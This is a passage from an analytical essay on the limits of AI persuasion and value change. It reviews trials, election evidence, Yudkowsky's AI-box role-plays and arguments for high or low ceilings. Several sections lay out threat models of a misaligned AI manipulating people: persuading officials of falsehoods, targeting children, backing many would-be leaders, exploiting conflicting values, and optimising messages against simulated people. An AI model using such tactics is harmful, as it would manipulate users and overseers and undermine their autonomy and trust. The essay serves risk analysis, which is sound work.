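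Tadepalli calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views strongly. He looked for large effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republican groups accounted for about 90% of that spending, but Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations reached a significant real audience.

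The low response rate is good evidence for his argument, but the election results are much weaker evidence. An AI-generated advertisement is a fixed message, and the trials found fixed messages less persuasive than conversations. Voters also had many other reasons to turn against Republicans, and a polling error of four points would hide an effect of half a point. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, before most of the models in these trials existed.

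*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar but more cautious view. Linch thinks current systems beat professionals in experiments but probably not in the real world, and stresses that it is surprisingly hard to know. He also defines persuasion much more broadly than these trials do, including building relationships, capturing attention, and inventing ideologies or religions, none of which a 14-minute conversation about a policy can test. Laboratory trials may therefore exaggerate how well AI can win over strangers on political questions while missing other ways it could influence people.

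Small effects could be worthwhile if they are cheap enough to produce. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but it is limited because reaching people still costs money even when a machine can write for almost nothing.

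### The missing measurements of values

Most of these trials recorded opinions or beliefs, and a few recorded what people did.

| Trial | What it measured | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy trial of 2024 | Belief | 2 months later |
| *Levers* study of 2025 | Attitudes to policies | 1 month later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policies | Attitudes to policies | 5 to 10 months later |
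| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Behaviour | About 4.5 months later |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief and willingness to post | Same session |
| Sabour and colleagues | Hypothetical choices | Same session |
| Reddit experiment | Public statements of a changed view | When users gave the award |
| Kalla | Attitudes to a policy | After 8 weeks of use |

An attitude to a policy combines beliefs and values. Someone may come to support a higher minimum wage because they now think it would cost fewer jobs, or because they now care more about low-paid workers. A rating from 0 to 100 can't distinguish these two reasons. Since the chatbots relied heavily on facts, most of the change in ratings is more likely to have come from beliefs than from values.

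Some trials tested moral advice from AI. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice affected people's judgements whichever side it took, but most thought they would have made the same judgement without it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. Both studies are about moral judgements, and someone can change their answer to a dilemma without caring any more or less about the people in it.

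*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that used values only to frame their arguments. The chatbots appealed to economic stability and national strength, for example, to try to change people's attitudes to defence spending. People with less rigid political commitments seemed more open to this, while some people with strong views became more attached to them.

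Feelings about a group of people are probably closer to values than opinions about a budget are. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reports in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that conversations with a chatbot lastingly reduced belief in these theories and made people more favourable towards Jews. But someone who stops believing that a group is plotting against them will naturally feel warmer towards its members, even if their values haven't changed.

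Steiner's argument about attractors suggested that a lasting corruption of values would look like an exaggeration of something people already feel. The evidence on whether chatbots can strengthen existing views is mixed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, found that GPT-4 could weaken people's political attitudes but not strengthen them. In the American election study, though, Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot became more supportive of her. Rating scales could also miss growing fanaticism, because people who already hold a strong view may have little room left to move on them.

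Attachment to the chatbot itself would be a different kind of change, because it gives a person something new to care about. *Tailored to you* describes a long-running trial from 2025 in which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, which had some effect on their attachment. But people readily become attached to pets, fictional characters and old cars, so a new attachment doesn't show that an AI could install any value it chose.

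None of these trials combined the checks needed to distinguish a change in values from a change in belief. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that researchers can contact thousands of participants again after several months. A trial of values could correct every false claim the chatbot made, contact participants again months later, and then offer them real choices on subjects the chatbot never mentioned.

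## The dispute over how far any input could go, 2023 to 2026

No trial has tested how far an AI could go in changing someone's values, so people have had to argue about the limits. In a post on 25 October 2023, which Tadepalli reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman forecast that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported the warning for Fox News. By October 2025 Altman was more worried about AIs that persuade people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). A year later Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive machines would "one-shot" many people, which is gaming slang for killing someone with a single hit. He said he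 might be one of them.

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. He also told the Utilitarian Podcast that it is really hard to persuade anyone over 30 of anything important.

Altman and Caplan could both be right. Altman's forecast only requires an AI to beat the best human persuaders. AI has already done that in laboratory conversations about policy, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results definitive. Caplan denies the possibility of something that no human persuader has ever done.

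### Five levels

One writer, in a forum post that took a day to write, sorted the possibilities into five levels.

| Level | What an AI could do | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a good salesman | None, since AI has already passed it |
| Ordinary human | Match the best car salesman at a local dealership | It can't offer a test drive, a job or a romance |
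| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to its cause | Such leaders may owe their success to circumstances |
| Hypnotic | Do this to huge numbers of people with a message for each, or make people do some things they never normally would | Tailoring may add little, and hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| Arbitrary control | Play a noise that makes a listener pick up an axe | The brain may be too complex to steer |

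The writer would be surprised by anything beyond personalised charisma on a mass scale, and very surprised by arbitrary control.

The levels rank control over behaviour, not influence over values. Someone whose arm moves when a noise plays hasn't started wanting to move it, but a follower of a charismatic leader may come to care about something new. The third level is therefore the most relevant to values, and some human leaders seem to have reached it with some of their followers.

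Even there, it's hard to say how much the leader contributed. Rasputin had great influence over Russia's last tsar and tsarina, but largely because she believed he could heal their son, who had haemophilia. Others at court were unimpressed, and some murdered him. An AI might not be able to repeat that kind of success at will, but it could wait for the right circumstances or create them. Lenin failed for years before he got his chance because of a war. An AI could back many would-be leaders at once and drop the ones who failed.

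### The case for a high ceiling

For any action a person is physically able to take, some brain state would make them take it. If an AI could put them in that state, it could make them take that action.

The difficulty is reaching such a brain state with words or pictures. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to insert proteins that made the neurons sensitive to light and then shine light on the exposed brain. Words give far less control. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10⁴³ possible ten-word messages, nearly all of them gibberish. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could only be on or off, the number of possible brain states would have about 26 billion digits, so ten words can reach almost none of them. The existence of such states is therefore no evidence that any message leads to them. This doesn't prove Caplan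 right, because a vast number of different states would lead to the same action, and a message has to reach only one.

A better argument starts with unusually persuasive people. Each successful salesman, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to at least one of them. An AI that had mastered all their methods could use whichever one suited its target.

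How much this would help depends on whether the methods work on different people. About 4% of guests at the Unification Church's workshops joined and were still members two years later. Suppose an AI had 20 methods that each worked on 4% of people. If the methods worked independently of one another, 56% of people would be susceptible to at least one, but the total would still be 4% if they all worked on the same people. The AI would also need to choose the right method early, because someone who has just turned down 19 appeals is unlikely to be receptive to another. Some methods also depend on who uses them. For example, a mother can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day partly because he knows she would be hurt if he didn't.

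People's preferences also conflict, and a persuader could exploit that. Suppose a man would rather visit Oslo than Rome, Paris than Oslo, and Rome than Paris. Someone could charge him £10 for each swap until he had his original ticket to Rome back and was £30 poorer. His preferences would be unchanged, and he would probably notice before going round again. A persuader could do more with conflicts between values. A woman who cares about both honesty and loyalty, and has never decided which matters more, might settle the question differently depending on which dilemmas a chatbot raised first. The change could last, but the chatbot could only push her towards an answer she was already open to.

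An AI may not need to persuade any particular person either. If it could win over one person in 1,000, it would almost certainly fail with Caplan, but it would gain about 1,000 followers by talking to a million people. It could also focus on children, as religions have long done, because they have fewer settled loyalties to compete with a new one.

An AI that needs a powerful person's cooperation might not have to change that person's values. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AIs could persuade government officials of specific falsehoods even if they couldn't persuade anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. A critic compared these AIs to technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have influence, though nobody would call them extremely persuasive. Another commenter replied that officials would come to trust an AI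 that had proved useful on many subjects and controlled much of the information they saw. This seems a plausible way to create false beliefs, but it bears on values mainly because trust would give the AI years of access to the officials.

### When persuasion is a bargain

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "persuasion", which some people use for bribery and blackmail as well as talk. In June 2025 a newsletter writer for Manifold, a play-money betting site, opened a bet on whether users could persuade him to settle it as "yes". He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and privately gave himself about an 80% chance of holding out.

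Users sent him cat pictures, threatened him with bad ratings and, in one case, threatened to cut off their own toes. By the end of the month they had pledged about $4,000 to charity, and he gave in. He thought the main lesson was that the people who wanted a "no" had pushed back harder whenever the other side made progress.

The donations worked because he already cared about the charities. An AI with money, or with someone's secrets, might get a great deal of obedience in the same way. But bribes and threats rely on what the target already wants to gain or avoid, so their success isn't evidence that words can give a person new values.

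### Yudkowsky's quiz show

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate what a superintelligence could do to them by talking. While drafting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, he made this argument in a dialogue that he later discarded. The dialogue is a quiz show about what a superintelligence could do, and most of the surprising answers are things that human researchers have already done. For example, computer scientists recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub as the phone. The phone's calculations slightly changed how much power it drew, which made the light flicker.

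One contestant, a sceptic, insists that people are ornery and can always refuse. The other suggests that a superintelligence could steer the conversation so that the sceptic refused everything and became sure that nobody could manipulate them. The sceptic would then think it was safe to keep talking, which might be the belief the AI was trying to produce. Yudkowsky compares the brain to software with terrible security, since nobody could guarantee that a brain never accepts a bad argument.

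The dialogue is a good warning against calling something impossible just because nobody can see how to do it. But Yudkowsky chose mostly examples that had turned out to be possible, so they can't show how often things that seem impossible turn out that way. Caplan's examples are skewed in the other direction. He told the podcast that AI risk belongs with the fanciful powers people have always dreamed of, such as flight, immortality and invisibility. He admits that humans did learn to fly, but they never gained most of the powers on the list.

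The attack on the phone needed the phone to keep using the same key for about an hour, and the attackers could repeat the measurement as often as they liked. A person who hears the same argument repeatedly, however, gets bored or suspicious, and can't be returned to their state before hearing it.

Yudkowsky has also played the part of an AI trapped in a computer and, using only text, talked some volunteers into letting him out. These role-plays are weak evidence, because he hasn't released the conversations and the volunteers knew he was human.

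### The case for a low ceiling

A far superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. A persuader limited to 500 words may have the same problem, however clever it is, and that is a good reason to doubt the ten fatal words. The limit matters less once people talk to an AI every day. Someone who reads its messages for an hour a day at 250 words a minute takes in about 5.5 million words a year, and the AI may also be able to use voices, pictures and video.

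The brain may also be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences soon grow into large ones. Disrupting such a system could be much easier than making it do something specific, as seizures suggest. An AI would then have little chance of choosing a sentence today that makes someone take a particular action next week. But a persuader who stays in contact doesn't need to predict that far ahead, because they can adjust to the person's responses along the way.

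An AI that only talks to someone also can't see how that person's brain is wired. People may differ in hidden ways, much as two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack written for one computer will usually fail on the other. But a fraudulent email can fool both computers' owners, because it exploits something the owners have in common. The reward schedules that steered people's choices worked on new players for a similar reason, though values depend more on each person's own history.

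The last objection is that people can leave. A user who feels bullied by a chatbot can close the laptop, and Tadepalli argues that this is the main reason AI does so much better in studies than in politics. A canvasser at the door is harder to get away from. The best reply is that the AI to worry about is one people don't want to leave, such as one they come back to every evening for advice, company or help with work. This may be why accidental persuasion is a more realistic worry than a hostile machine that has to win an argument with a stranger.

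### Did people evolve to resist?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who wrote *Not Born Yesterday*, thinks people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he started from an argument Richard Dawkins and a colleague made in the 1970s and 1980s that communication can last only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening usually harmed listeners, they would evolve to stop listening, much as cave animals can lose their sight.

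Even enemies can communicate if the signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which a sick or old gazelle can't do, so the dogs can treat the jumping as a sign that the chase would fail. A foetus, by contrast, has no reliable way to show its mother how much food it needs. The foetus and mother each produce huge amounts of hormones to counteract the other's, and these convey no useful information.

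Mercier thinks human ancestors probably began suspicious and grew more open to what others told them, whereas many people imagine an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly learned suspicion. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to something they might want, because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans could safely rely on what others told them only because they also had ways of checking it. He calls these abilities "open vigilance", and says people today more often reject good information than accept bad information.

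He also points out that people can hold a belief without acting as if it were true. Employees who have seen their boss shredding documents tend to keep quiet because they are afraid. People who believe the CIA organised the September 11 attacks say so openly, although an agency that had done that would be a dangerous enemy. If many false beliefs are this shallow, a persuader who changes what people say may have changed little else.

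In 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, Mercier argues that even a superhuman AI wouldn't be that persuasive. One objection is distribution shift, since vigilance evolved among people who knew one another, and machines can write endlessly. When the interviewer compared the modern flood of information to junk food, Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%, which isn't bad given so much temptation. But a 10% surplus can make a person very overweight over several years. Values could also change slowly, without anything seeming to go wrong on any single day.

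The evolutionary argument also applies only to the average message. Suppose 99 messages out of 100 each benefit the listener by one unit and the last does 50 units of harm. Listening still brings a net gain of 49 units, so evolution would preserve the habit and leave the listener open to the harmful message. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks because responding to begging calls is usually beneficial. Evolution also couldn't have prepared people for a message that no human has ever sent, just as it didn't prepare gulls to avoid giant eggs. Mercier gives good reasons to expect people to resist most persuasion most of the time, but those reasons can't rule out rare exceptions, which an optimiser would search for.

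### What it costs to practise on people

*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* argues that any naturally evolved mind, even an alien one, would have undiscovered weaknesses. It says a civilisation could hardly begin to find them until it could record and experiment on thousands or millions of its members, as social media companies now can. The large numbers matter because people's reactions vary so much that a small improvement is easy to miss.

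Suppose a researcher gives one message to one group and a slightly different message to another. Let n be the number of people in each group and d the true difference between the two effects, in standard deviations. The measured difference will typically be off by √(2/n) through chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time, the researcher needs d to be about 2.8 times that error. Solving for n gives

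n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Kalla's open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations compared with no persuasion at all, and about 125 people per group would be enough to detect that. But someone trying to improve a message that already works is looking for much smaller gains. Detecting a gain of 0.02 standard deviations takes 40,000 people per group, or 80,000 for one comparison. That is more than 11 times the number who took part in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

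If such gains added up at all, a hundred of them would total two standard deviations, enough to move an average person past the 97th percentile. Finding them one after another would take 8 million people, and 50 years if each comparison took six months to check whether the effect on people's values had lasted.

Fading makes small gains even harder to detect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about 15% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after several months. If a gain of 0.02 faded that much, the lasting gain would be 0.003, and detecting it would take about 1.8 million people per group.

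Researchers can use fewer people if they measure everyone beforehand. If the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.9 with the later ones, they need only about a fifth as many. They can also test many messages at once and stop testing the weak ones early. A platform with 100 million users could run 1,250 comparisons of 80,000 people at the same time. It could easily learn which message people click on, and AI companies could search their logs for conversations that end with a user saying "you convinced me", but neither a click nor a polite concession shows that a person's values have changed.

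### Practising on simulated people

The AI would need fewer tests on real people if it first practised on simulated ones. A language model could play thousands of characters with different histories and opinions. The AI could try millions of messages on these characters, then test only the best few on real people.

The limit is then the simulator's accuracy. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 messages whose true effects vary around zero, typically by 0.02 standard deviations, and a simulator predicts each effect with a typical error of 0.06. The top-scoring message will appear to have an effect of about 0.2, but its real effect will average about 0.02, because its high score comes mainly from a large error in its favour.

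Searching more messages barely increases the real effect. The best of a million messages would appear to have an effect of about 0.3, but its real effect would be about 0.03. Halving the simulator's error and searching only the original 1,000 messages would increase the real effect slightly more than searching a million with the original error.

This calculation overstates what the attacker could do, because it treats the simulator's errors as random. An optimiser that can keep rewriting a message will tend towards messages the simulator gets most wrong, much as the search for sentences that excite the language network ended up with word lists. The attacker can correct the simulator by testing messages on real people, but checking a gain of 0.02 again takes 80,000 people. To simulate how values change over years, the model would also have to learn from records of such changes, which are scarce.

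The sample sizes limit only what an AI could learn by trial and error, and it might avoid much of that by understanding people well enough to work out what would move them. Existing models learned a lot about persuasion from reading, and they beat expert debaters without practising on anything like 8 million people. But they have had far less practice at influencing people than at predicting what people write, and it's unclear how much practice a better understanding could replace.

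### Seconds or years

Caplan's ten words would have to work in seconds, but a change in values could take years. Some of the objections apply much better to one case than to the other.

| Reason to expect a low ceiling | Against instant control | Against slow change in values |
|---|---|---|
| Words carry little information | Strong | Weak, because the contact adds up |
| The brain is chaotic | Strong | Weak, because a persuader can keep adjusting |
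| Nobody can see a person's wiring | Strong | Moderate, because people reveal a lot about themselves over time |
| People can walk away | Weak, because it would be over too soon | Strong, unless they want to stay |
| People evolved to be vigilant | Moderate, because it mostly concerns claims they can judge | Moderate, because it allows rare or gradual failures |
| Practising on people is expensive | Weak, because quick reactions are cheap to measure | Strong for new methods |

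The reasons for expecting a high ceiling are less evenly split between instant control and gradual change. Only the point about brain states supports instant control, and it gives no way to reach those states. Combining the methods of many persuaders, settling someone's conflicting values and choosing susceptible targets all take time, and all could really change what a person cares about.

Years of contact make it easier for an attacker to influence one person but much harder to find out which methods work, because each experiment also takes years. An AI that wanted people to adopt some strange new value would have to run these long experiments. It wouldn't need them, or 80,000 volunteers, if it relied on offering attention, flattery and a sense of purpose, which are methods people have been testing on one another for centuries.
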